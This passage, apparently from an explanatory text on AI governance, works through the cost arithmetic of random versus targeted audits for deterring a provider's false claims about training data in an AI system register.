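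Random audits deter false claims only if they are frequent enough. In the earlier example, AIEduX gained €50,000 from its false claim about training data and would lose €500,000 if caught. Suppose an audit with full access to the data costs €20,000 and has a 90% chance of exposing the lie. A yearly budget of €200,000 pays for ten audits. If these are spread randomly over 2,000 entries, AIEduX's expected loss is only €2,250, so the false claim is still profitable.

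The authority could instead draw all ten from the 80 systems that supervise exams. AIEduX would then face a one-in-eight chance of an audit and an expected loss of €56,250, just enough to make the lie unprofitable. But the other 1,920 entries would get no thorough audits that year, so the authority would have to decide where false entries do the most harm. Giving every provider the same one-in-eight chance would take 250 audits a year and cost €5 million, or €2,500 for each entry in the register.
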